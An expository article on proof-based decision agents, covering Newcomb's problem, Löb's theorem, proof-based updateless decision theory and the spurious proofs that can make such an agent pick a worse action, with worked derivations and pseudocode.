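# Building a decision agent from a theorem prover that reasons about the agent's own choices

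## The agent, the world and the theorem prover

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for formal proofs about what follows from each action open to it. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, usually describes a chooser from outside, with a rule that picks an action using a table of actions, states of the world and payoffs. A proof-based agent has no such table and is part of the world that produces the payoffs, so it has to work out by proof how they depend on what it does. The design dates from 2009 and 2010 and rests on results about self-reference that logicians obtained between 1931 and 1955.

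The model consists of two programs. The world program, U(), takes no input and returns a number, the utility. While running, it calls the agent program, A(), which also takes no input and returns an action, coded as a whole number. Both programs are deterministic, and A() has the full source code of both, so the only information it lacks is the results of computations that have not finished yet, including its own. The designer's task is to write one A() that makes U() return as high a number as possible in many different worlds, without knowing in advance which one will call it.

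Several people developed this picture on the community blog LessWrong. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an algorithm that has its own source code, has preferences about how certain other programs run, and picks the output that makes them run the way it most prefers. His proposal, later called updateless decision theory, left the hardest part to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply beliefs about the consequences of each output. Vladimir Nesov developed the idea that an agent can control a program through any fact that follows logically from the agent's decision, wherever in the program that fact matters. Then Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced Dai's unspecified subroutine with a search for proofs. He claimed only the formalization as his own and credited the ideas behind it to Nesov,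 Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose timeless decision theory had started the discussion. Nesov (2010) presented his own contribution a few weeks later in *Controlling Constant Programs*.

### Two test problems

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the player to take both. The predictor is reliable, and the contents are fixed before the player chooses. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever it holds, yet the people who take only the second are the ones who get the $1,000,000. Philosophers still disagree about which of these considerations should decide the choice. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes in a version where they are transparent, while granting that almost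 everyone who takes one ends up rich.

Slepnev wrote the problem as a world program. In a notation close to Python, with action 1 for taking the second box only and action 2 for taking both:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. Because A() is deterministic, both calls return the same value, so U() can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000, and no agent program can make it return 1,001,000.

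It may seem that A() needs no theorem prover for this. It cannot simply run U(), since U() would call A(), which would run U() again, without end. But it could replace every call to A() in the text of U() by the constant 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and compare. Readers of both posts suggested this, and Slepnev granted that where the calls are in plain view his method adds little. Nesov gave the case where substitution fails. Let the predictor run a different program, A2(), whose text looks nothing like A() but which returns the same output:

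```
def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Substituting constants for the one visible call to A() does not change the prediction, A2(). Action 2 then looks $1,000 better whatever A2() returns, and an agent that acts on this comparison gets $1,000. An agent that can prove A2() = A() compares the actions correctly. Nesov concluded that a problem statement should not mark where the decision enters. U2() is a constant program with no parameter to vary, so the agent has to work out how U2() depends on its decision from the two source codes.

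The other test problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it (Hofstadter, 1983, *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*). Only the order of the payoffs matters, so suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study the game between programs that can read each other's source code, where the usual argument for defection can fail. For instance, if U() calls A() for both players, their moves must match, so the only possible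 payoffs are 3 each or 1 each.

### How a program can contain its own source

A program cannot hold its own text as a plain piece of data, because the text would have to include the data, which would have to include the text, and so on. Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that rebuilds its text from a template. A two-line example in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
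```

The string s is a template of the whole program with one slot, and the second line fills the slot with a quoted copy of s. The result is the program's exact source code. A longer program built the same way can pass its source code to a proof search instead of printing it.

One use of the trick needs no proofs. The post *Loebian cooperation version 2* describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that builds its own source by quining, compares it with the opponent's, and cooperates only if the two are identical. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit the program. However, Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the program defects against an opponent that behaves exactly as it does but has different formatting. Comparing texts fails here for the same reason that substituting constants failed in U2().

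Logic has its own version of the quine, the diagonal lemma. Assign a code number to every formula of arithmetic, so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. The lemma states that for every formula C(x) there is a sentence B for which arithmetic proves

B ↔ C(⌜B⌝),

where ⌜B⌝ is the code number of B. To build B, let sub(x) be the code number of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the open slot of formula number x. Let D(x) be the formula C(sub(x)), let d be the code number of D, and take B to be D(d). Then B is the sentence C(sub(d)), and sub(d) is the code number of D(d), which is B. The formula D plays the part of the template s, and d that of its quoted copy.

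### Proof systems and three kinds of prover

A proof system consists of a formal language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving one formula from others. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A short program, called a proof checker, can test each line mechanically. The usual system in this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover zero, successor, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA is about whole numbers, but a number can encode the complete record of a program's run, so PA can also express statements such as "A() returns 1". When a program halts, PA proves what it returns, because one can write out the run step by step as a proof.

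Given a proof checker, "try every proof up to length n" can be written as a program. It generates every string of up to n symbols, passes each to the checker, and stops when it finds a proof of the desired statement or runs out of strings. The program always halts, but it is hopeless in practice because an alphabet of 15 symbols gives more than 10^117 strings of length 100, and few interesting proofs are that short. A commenter objected to Slepnev that such an agent could not solve even his toy version of Newcomb's problem. Slepnev agreed that the scheme was "completely impractical" and suggested that a more realistic agent might take proofs from elsewhere, such as books on game theory, and only check them. The enumeration matters because its behaviour is easy to reason about. If it finds no proof, then no proof of length n or less exists.

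Theorem provers used in practice search heuristically, trying promising steps first and eventually giving up. Levine sketches one for inequalities that either produces a formal, machine-checkable proof or returns "unknown". As long as a checker verifies the output, the proofs it finds are as trustworthy as those from a blind but complete search. But "unknown" may mean that the statement is false, that no short proof exists, or that the heuristics led the search the wrong way. An agent that reacts to the absence of a proof will therefore behave differently with this kind of prover than with a complete one.

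Some restricted languages have a decision algorithm, which halts on every formula with a correct yes or no. PA as a whole has none, but there is one for the small part of PA that consists of statements built from "it is provable that" and the logical connectives. The logic of these statements is called GL, or provability logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, an algorithm can decide GL using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. Later agents are built inside this fragment so that a computer can work out what they do.

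### Soundness, consistency and Löb's theorem

A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Soundness implies consistency, since contradictions are not true, but the converse fails. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is consistent but unsound. Consistency still matters, because an agent using an inconsistent system could find a proof of any statement in the system's language.

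Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that unprovability is always relative to a system, and that any statement one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. Someone analysing an agent from outside may therefore assume that PA is sound and draw conclusions about the agent that the agent's own prover cannot reach. In this area, it often matters whether a proof assumes soundness or only consistency. Popescu and Traytel's *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant* (2021), for example, gives a machine-checked proof of a version of the second theorem that does not assume soundness, whereas an earlier machine-checked proof did.

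Two notations keep the inside and the outside apart. "PA ⊢ P" is a claim made about PA: there is a proof of P. "□P" is a sentence of arithmetic, one that PA can use in its own proofs, which states that some number codes a proof of P. Three facts connect them, the derivability conditions:

- D1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce it.
- D2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Chaining two proofs together gives a proof.
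- D3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P. This is D1 again, now proved within PA.

D1 applies only to what PA proves without extra assumptions. If P follows from PA together with a hypothesis X, X does not necessarily yield □P, because the box still means provability in PA alone, as *Löb's Lemma* points out.

Anyone who trusts PA will accept, for every sentence P, that if PA proves P then P is true (□P → P). Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA itself proves this implication only when it also proves P. He was answering a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

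**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

So PA proves the implication only when it proves P. The computer scientist Michael Norrish introduces the theorem in his lecture *Gödel II* as "by far the weirdest result of the course". The proof is short. Suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → P).
2. PA ⊢ □(B → (□B → P)), by D1 applied to the left-to-right half of step 1.
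3. PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → P), by D2.
4. PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □P), by D2 again.
5. PA ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. PA ⊢ □B → □P, from steps 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □B → P, from step 6 and the supposition.
8. PA ⊢ B, from step 7 and the right-to-left half of step 1.
9. PA ⊢ □B, by D1.
10. PA ⊢ P, from steps 7 and 9.

The supposition enters only at step 7. Everything before it holds for any P at all.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is a falsehood, written ⊥. "If ⊥ is provable then ⊥" is equivalent to "⊥ is not provable", which is the statement that PA is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a falsehood. *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* instead derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose again that PA proves □P → P, and consider the system PA + ¬P. It proves that PA does not prove P, which amounts to proving that PA + ¬P is consistent.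 By Gödel's second theorem, PA + ¬P is inconsistent, so PA proves P. Many readers will find this proof easier to believe than the ten steps.

A program that Slepnev, under the username Cousin it, analysed in *AI cooperation in practice* shows most clearly how Löb's theorem applies to agents. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1, and if it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0. The program returns 1, though this isn't obvious from the code. PA can prove from the source code that if there is a proof of "the program returns 1", then the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove that the program returns 1, and the first search finds such a proof. The same reasoning does not work for 2, because the program reaches its second search only if the first has failed, and a proof in PA can't simply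 assume that it has.

This short version ignores the limit on proof length. Slepnev's own argument has twelve steps, uses six increasing length bounds, and works if the overall limit is large enough. It also requires an exhaustive search. With a heuristic prover, "if a proof exists, the program finds it" may be false, in which case the implication that Löb's theorem requires no longer follows from the source code.

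Patrick LaVictoire later wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose papers often cite it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes his explanation that the theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Conditionals with false premises

A proof-based agent tries to prove statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and takes roughly the action with the highest proved u. In PA, as in most of mathematics, "if P then Q" is the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, regardless of Q. In ordinary speech, however, "If I had jumped off the bridge, I would have flown" sounds false even if I didn't jump.

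Suppose that A() returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. Then "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000" is true because its condition is false, and so is the same sentence with 5,000,000 or any other number as the payoff. The agent therefore can't choose an action just by knowing that such statements are true. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave the example of a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent believes the adviser, takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements were true, but the first was true only because the agent took action 2. Slepnev replied that the difference between true and provable statements might be "the heart of decision theory".

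Requiring a proof narrows down the conditionals. The one with 1,000 has a short proof from the source code of U() alone, which consists of replacing A() with 2 and adding up. The one with 5,000,000 has no such proof. If PA proved both, it would have proved that action 2 implies two different values of U(), and therefore that A() does not return 2. In a world like this one, where the right conditionals are easy to prove, PA can prove a wrong one only if it can also prove that the agent will not take the action in question.

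## Choosing an action by proving what follows from it

Slepnev's agent goes through every proof up to a maximum length N, notes each one that ends in a statement of the form "A() = a implies U() = u", and returns the action that goes with the highest u. In pseudocode:

```
def A():
    found = []
    for text in every string of at most N symbols:
        if text is a valid PA proof:
            s = last line of text
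            if s has the form "A() = a implies U() = u":
                add (a, u) to found
    if found is empty:
        return 1        # arbitrary default
    return the a from the pair in found with the highest u
```

The A() inside the quotation marks stands for the agent's own source code, which the program obtains by quining. A() only works through a finite list of strings and never runs U() or itself. Two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore don't call each other forever, as a reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* worried they would.

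Let (a, u) be the pair on which the agent acts. The agent returns a, so the condition "A() = a" is true. If PA is sound, the proved conditional "if A() = a, then U() = u" is also true, so the agent receives u, the highest utility for which it found a proof. Most of the conditionals on its list have false conditions, since A() returns only one action. The agent makes the condition of the one it uses true by returning a.

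PA's consistency is enough here. Both programs halt, so PA proves what each returns. If U() returned something other than u, PA would prove both U() = u and its negation.

This guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. If the list contains a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, the agent will take action 2 and get 1,000. The argument does not show whether action 1 would have brought 5.

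### Newcomb's problem, line by line

In the world program for Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the second box and action 2 is taking both. U() first fills box2 and then adds up what the agent receives. Each proof follows these two steps.

The proof for action 1:

1. Suppose A() = 1.
2. Then A() is not 2, so U() sets box2 to 1,000,000.
3. For the same reason, U() adds nothing from box1 and returns 1,000,000.
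4. Therefore A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000.

The proof for action 2:

1. Suppose A() = 2.
2. Then U() sets box2 to 0.
3. U() adds the 1,000 in box1 and returns 1,000.
4. Therefore A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000.

If N is large enough to cover these proofs, the agent takes one box. Its list contains a payoff of 1,000,000, and it always receives the highest payoff on its list, so it receives at least 1,000,000. An agent that takes both boxes gets 1,000. A misleading proof that action 1 implies a payoff of 0 would not change the agent's choice, because it ranks actions by the highest value it has found for each.

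One reader asked why the agent could not follow this argument itself, prove that it does not take both boxes, and then prove that taking both boxes implies any payoff at all. The reader concluded, and Slepnev confirmed, that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA can prove A() ≠ 2 another way, by writing out the whole run of A(), but that run includes a check of every string of up to N symbols, so the proof is far longer than N. No other proof of A() ≠ 2 can be well under N symbols, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof that action 2 implies a payoff of 2,000,000. The agent would then find that proof and take both boxes, and PA would be inconsistent.

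Neither proof uses A()'s source code. Both need only the places where U() calls A(), so they would be the same however long A() was. This is why a modest N is enough for Newcomb's problem. Slepnev thought that most proofs of this kind, perhaps all, don't need A()'s source code.

How well the agent does also depends on the kind of world it is in. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, calls a world "behavioral" if any two agents that return the same action in it get the same utility. Newcomb's problem is behavioral because the predictor responds only to the choice, not to the reasoning behind it. Slepnev conceded that his agent is not guaranteed to do well in a world that inspects its source code or counts its computing steps. Such a world could penalise any one program it singles out, so no program can do well in all such worlds.

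### A program whose own code decides the matter

In the program that Cousin it analysed in 2010, by contrast, everything turns on the agent's own source. There is no U(), only a program looking for proofs about its output:

```
def main():
    if provable("main() = 1", nmax): return 1
    if provable("main() = 2", nmax): return 2
    if provable("main() = 3", nmax): return 3
    return 0
```

The function provable(s, nmax) tries every proof of length up to nmax. Let P be the sentence "main() = 1". The short argument from Löb's theorem that the program returns 1 ignored the limit. With the limit, each box has to say how long a proof it allows. Take increasing lengths n1 to n6, all below nmax, and write □₁X for "X has a proof of length at most n1", □₂X for the same with n2, and so on. A condensed version of Slepnev's proof then runs as follows, every step being a theorem of PA:

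1. B ↔ (□₁B → P), for a sentence B that the diagonal lemma supplies.
2. □₆P → P, from the source code of main().
3. □₁B → (□₄□₁B → □₅P), from step 1 by chaining proofs together.
4. □₁B → □₂□₁B, because PA can verify a proof of length n1 with a somewhat longer proof.
5. □₁B → □₅P, from steps 3 and 4, as n2 is below n4.
6. □₁B → P, from steps 2 and 5, as n5 is below n6.
7. B, from steps 1 and 6.
8. □₁B, if the proof that ends in step 7 is no longer than n1.
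9. P, from steps 6 and 8.

Step 8 works if n1 is large enough, although it looks circular because the proof of step 7 mentions n1 and must also fit within n1. Writing down a number takes only as many symbols as it has digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than n1 does. The value of nmax must be larger than n1.

Step 2 depends on the agent's code. Suppose the first branch returned 2 instead of 1. A proof of "main() = 1" would then make the program return 2, so no such proof exists if PA is consistent. But □P → P now holds when P is "main() = 2", because if that sentence has a proof, the program returns 2 from the second branch, unless it has already returned 2 from the first. By Löb's theorem, the altered program returns 2. Changing one digit in the agent's source changes its output, although the program receives no information about an outside world.

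The argument needs an exhaustive search, which step 2 relies on, and an nmax above some threshold. If nmax is tiny, main() returns 0. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about programs that cooperate when they find a proof that their opponent cooperates. They defect if the limit is too small for any proof to fit, and cooperate for large limits. Step 4 also requires the proof system to be reasonably efficient at checking its own proofs. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Andrew Critch's theorem for limited searches assumed that checking a proof of length ℓ takes a proof whose length is linear in ℓ. The 2026 paper replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound and finds that the weaker bound suffices.

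### Proof-based updateless decision theory

Slepnev wrote his rule as a program that could run in principle. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use almost the same rule as a definition of the best choice, and call it proof-based updateless decision theory (proof-based UDT). It takes a finite set of policies and a finite list of outcomes:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
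    for each policy p:
        if PA proves "A() = p implies U() = o":
            return p
return the first policy in the set
```

A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The theory is "updateless" because it picks a policy before taking the actual observation into account. It sets no limit on proof length and uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops, to find out whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable in a definition that nobody is meant to run.

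The main example is retro-blackmail. A researcher who is known to be honest has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each. The system can deactivate the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only after becoming confident from the source code that the system will pay. In the full version, the system can modify itself after the researcher obtains the code, but the worked example leaves this out.

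The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 (no blackmail), −100 (blackmail, and the system pays) and −150 (blackmail, and the system refuses). The algorithm first looks for a proof that Pay implies outcome 0. If A() returns Pay, the researcher predicts this and releases the virus, so the outcome is −100 and the algorithm should find no such proof. It then tries Refuse. If A() returns Refuse, the researcher predicts this too, and there is no blackmail. PA proves that Refuse implies 0, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

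The step that rejects Pay needs more care, because "A() = Pay implies U() = 0" is true if the agent refuses to pay. PA proves that Pay implies −100, so it could prove that Pay implies 0 only if it also proved that A() does not return Pay. But the algorithm checks whether Pay implies 0 before it checks any other statement, so it would then return Pay, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen. The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it has proved it will not take, gives the same protection through an explicit instruction.

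### What the proofs replace

Evidential decision theory rates an action by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. In a deterministic world with a complete description, every action except the one the agent takes has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Adding some randomness makes them defined but not useful. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes its best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking this action, the agent has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. A proof search avoids the zero-probability problem because a conditional about an action has a definite meaning in PA whether or not the agent takes the action.

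Causal decision theory instead changes the agent's action in a model of cause and effect and holds fixed everything the action does not cause. In retro-blackmail, the researcher's prediction stays fixed, since it comes from a copy of the agent's original code. Once the virus is out, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the causal agent pays. It would also reject a free modification that made it refuse to pay. If it is certain that the researcher's copy would reject the modification, it expects blackmail either way, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid being modified.

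A causal theory that chooses policies instead of actions still pays in the retro blackmail, although Soares and Fallenstein grant that it refuses in an easier version. The system and the researcher's copy are the same program, so they must return the same output even though neither causes the other's behaviour. A proof about U() can use this logical fact. Causal theory also needs a model in which the agent's action appears as a single, separate item, which is hard to supply for an agent made of transistors and spread over several machines. A proof search doesn't require anyone to locate the agent in the world beforehand, because any proof that relates U() to A() has to establish the dependence wherever it is.

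*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The copy always makes the same move, so neither action provably leads to 3. Cooperation provably leads to 2, so the algorithm cooperates. Slepnev warned that even slightly unequal payoffs for the two players break the symmetry that makes this easy.

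Soares and Fallenstein give an example that counts against proof-based UDT. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the UDT agent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets less. Years earlier, Slepnev raised a similar case in which the opponent is a program that always returns 9, and a reader defended taking 1. If the opponent plays 9 regardless of how the agent reasons, 1 is the agent's best choice. If someone chose 9 because they expected the agent to give in, then the world program contains that expectation, and the agent's choice affects it. The reader admitted having no formal version of this defence. It seems right for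 the fixed program but less helpful against the human, whose reasoning about UDT is loose and may not support a proof either way.

### What the rule leaves open

Nothing in U() determines the limit N. Slepnev himself later objected, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, that it is "a magic constant in the code". If N is too small, the agent misses proofs it needs. Without a limit, the search for all proofs never ends, so the agent has to stop at some point, when it may have found a misleading conditional but not the correct one. A halting oracle would solve both problems, but no program can implement one.

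The rule also ignores every action about which the agent has proved nothing. Suppose that action 1 provably yields utility 1, while action 2 yields utility 100 but the shortest proof of this is longer than N. The agent takes action 1, although its failure to find a proof about action 2 is no evidence against action 2. If the agent has found no proofs, it needs a default. Slepnev suggested a random action or zero, and the version in *From halting oracles to modal logic* returns the first action. Slepnev's oracle agent gives up if any action lacks a proved utility. A reader proposed treating such actions as having utility 0 whenever some other action provably yields more than 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the agent optimal. He noted that worlds where some actions lack a proved utility often arise from games between players in unequal positions.

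Another reader proposed a way to use partial knowledge. The agent would look for proofs of "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is any unproved assumption, and average the values of u for each action, giving shorter assumptions more weight. Slepnev pointed out that X can be a falsehood. Every payoff follows from a falsehood, so the averages mean nothing. The reader withdrew the proposal in that form.

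Finally, the agent may prove several values for one action. PA then also proves that the agent does not take this action, so it can prove any value for it. The basic agent keeps the highest value it finds. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that tests possible values for each action in a set order and keeps the first one it can prove, with no limit on proof length. He shows that this agent always keeps either the true value or the first value in the order. If the first value tested for the best action is low, the agent may keep it and choose another action. The conditional "if the agent takes the best action, it gets the low value" is then true because the agent did not take that action.

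## Proofs that make a bad choice come true

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

This is the five-and-ten problem, and the right answer is obviously to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that has both source codes and still takes the $5:

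```
def A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 implies U() = x) and (A() = 10 implies U() = y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10
    if the search found a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that taking the $5 is better. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though nobody would expect the proof to exist.

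### How the agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

Let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 implies U() = 5) and (A() = 10 implies U() = 0)". Let □P mean that P has a proof within reach of the agent's search. PA can reason from the two source codes as follows:

1. Suppose □P.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, A() returns 5.
3. U() pays what the agent takes, so U() returns 5.
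4. Therefore "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" is true.
5. A() does not return 10, so "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" is true as well, because its condition is false.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give P.
7. So □P → P, without the supposition.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Because the search has a limit, step 8 strictly speaking needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem and a search long enough for the theorem to apply.

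Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes the $5. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives a more general definition: an evaluation of an action that is too low and that the agent can prove only because the evaluation is self-fulfilling.

PA also proves the correct sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10, in a few lines from the source code of U(). The agent may well find this proof first, but the proof has no effect, because only one with x > y changes what the agent does. The two sentences don't contradict each other, since together they imply only that A() does not return 10.

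More computing time makes the agent's choice worse. An agent that stops searching early finds no proof of P and takes the $10 by default, while one that searches longer takes the $5. A little uncertainty doesn't necessarily help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way within that 95%.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the agent to a simpler rule. U() returns 10 if the agent takes the $10, so the second half of P can be true only if the agent doesn't take it. P is therefore equivalent to "A() = 5", and the agent's rule becomes "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take it; otherwise I take the $10". The post compares this to someone who would rather drink coffee than die, but who follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I do it". By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists in both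 cases, so the person kills themselves and the agent takes the $5. Slepnev's program that returns 1 if it can prove that it returns 1 works the same way, but nothing is at stake in what it returns.

P would not make Slepnev's original agent take the $5. That agent keeps the highest value it has proved for each action, so once it has the short proof that taking the $10 yields 10, a second proof that the same action yields 0 makes no difference. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is vulnerable because it acts on a single sentence that favours the $5.

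### Why the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having their agent treat the two actions differently. A proof can make it take the $5, but it takes the $10 only by default. With the two roles swapped in the code, the same derivation makes the agent take the $10 and prove that taking the $5 yields nothing.

A fairer agent would look for any sentence of this form with different values for x and y, stop at the first proof, and take the action with the higher value. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct sentence has a very short proof. The sentence corresponding to P is then false, so PA, which is sound, does not prove it. When a theorem prover is part of an agent and the theorems are about that agent, the order of search can affect which statements are true, and so which are theorems, as well as how soon the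 prover reaches them.

The derivation fails for the fairer agent at step 2. Even if P has a proof, the agent may not act on it, because it may already have stopped at another proof. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* uses this as an objection to the whole argument. If the agent stops at the first proof that favours either action, it would have to prove that no proof favouring the $10 comes earlier, which it cannot do in general. If it looks only for P, the derivation works, but then its designer has "hard-coded" it to look for one arbitrary statement. According to the post, such an agent can only take the $5 or run forever.

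The agent in *Embedded Agency* fits neither description exactly. It has a time limit and a default, so it can take the $10, and it ignores proofs that favour the $10, so step 2 is valid. The complaint about hard-coding is still partly right, because a designer who wanted the agent to take the larger bill would have no reason to make it ignore those proofs. A commenter replied that the problem doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, but tests what an agent's reasoning would look like if it took the $5. The commenter thinks failure is "not at all inevitable", and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before running the test on it.

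The same obstacle came up in the comments on Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012, posted as cousin_it). A reader, orthonormal, asked about an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one showing that some action is best, and whether someone could write a world program that guarantees that a particular spurious proof comes first. Slepnev didn't know. Another reader, gRR, tried to construct such a world, using S for the bad statement that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5.

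gRR expected Löb's theorem to supply a proof of S. Slepnev answered that "if S is provable, then S" does not follow from the two programs, because the agent could find a different proof earlier. gRR pointed to the programs that cooperate with each other by means of Löb's theorem. Those programs, Slepnev replied, look for a proof of only one statement and never stop early because they have found something else.

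gRR then changed the world program so that it would falsify any rival statement whose proof it found before a proof of S. A rival proof could then come first only if the proof system was unsound. But the agent's own reasoning can't rule that out, Slepnev objected, since a system that proved its own soundness would also prove its own consistency. In another version, S was provable whatever the agent did. gRR withdrew it, because that world pays 5 for action 1 and nothing for any other action, so an agent that takes action 1 makes no mistake. A further attempt had the world search for proofs in PA with the consistency of PA as an extra axiom, and Slepnev gave a case in which one of its steps fails. None of the attempts settled orthonormal's question.

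Demski and Garrabrant make a stronger claim in *Embedded Agency*, that searching for short proofs first stops working when the world becomes harder to predict. The correct proof gets longer because it has to follow the world's complicated computation, while a spurious proof can skip the computation and stay short. But they don't derive this for the agent that accepts any proof, and Slepnev's objection applies to the claim. A short spurious proof would also have to show, in few steps, that the agent doesn't stop at some other proof first.

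### A valid proof supplied from outside

Slepnev's own example avoids the difficulty because it has a separate program that looks for only one statement. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. Nesov and orthonormal had asked for a formal version.

The agent in the example receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem in its own way. Slepnev first tried to put a fixed proof into the world program, but the proof would have had to mention the agent running on that very proof, and no proof is long enough to contain a complete copy of itself along with other text. He therefore replaced the proof with a short program, Q(), that generates it:

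```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of a statement of the form
        "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u, and
         A(Q()) != a implies U() <= u":
        return a
    otherwise: choose an action in some other way
```

Action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields 10. The agent looks for a proof that some action a yields u and that no other action yields more, which seems to be the right criterion.

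Let X be the statement the agent checks for, with a = 1 and u = 5 filled in. Its first half is that action 1 implies a payoff of 5, and its second half is that any other action implies a payoff of at most 5. Q() searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. Since X mentions Q() and Q() looks for X, quining has to supply each with the text of the other. Suppose that X is provable. Then Q() returns a proof of X, the agent verifies it, and A(Q()) returns 1. U() returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its condition is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if X is provable, then X. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, so Q() finds a proof and the agent settles for 5.

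The argument works no matter how much worse action 1 is than the others, and a suitable Q() could lead the agent to any action. Slepnev's "one possible conclusion" was that an agent of this kind can't safely trust a prover merely because it returns only valid proofs. Checking the proofs doesn't help, because the agent already checks them and finds no errors.

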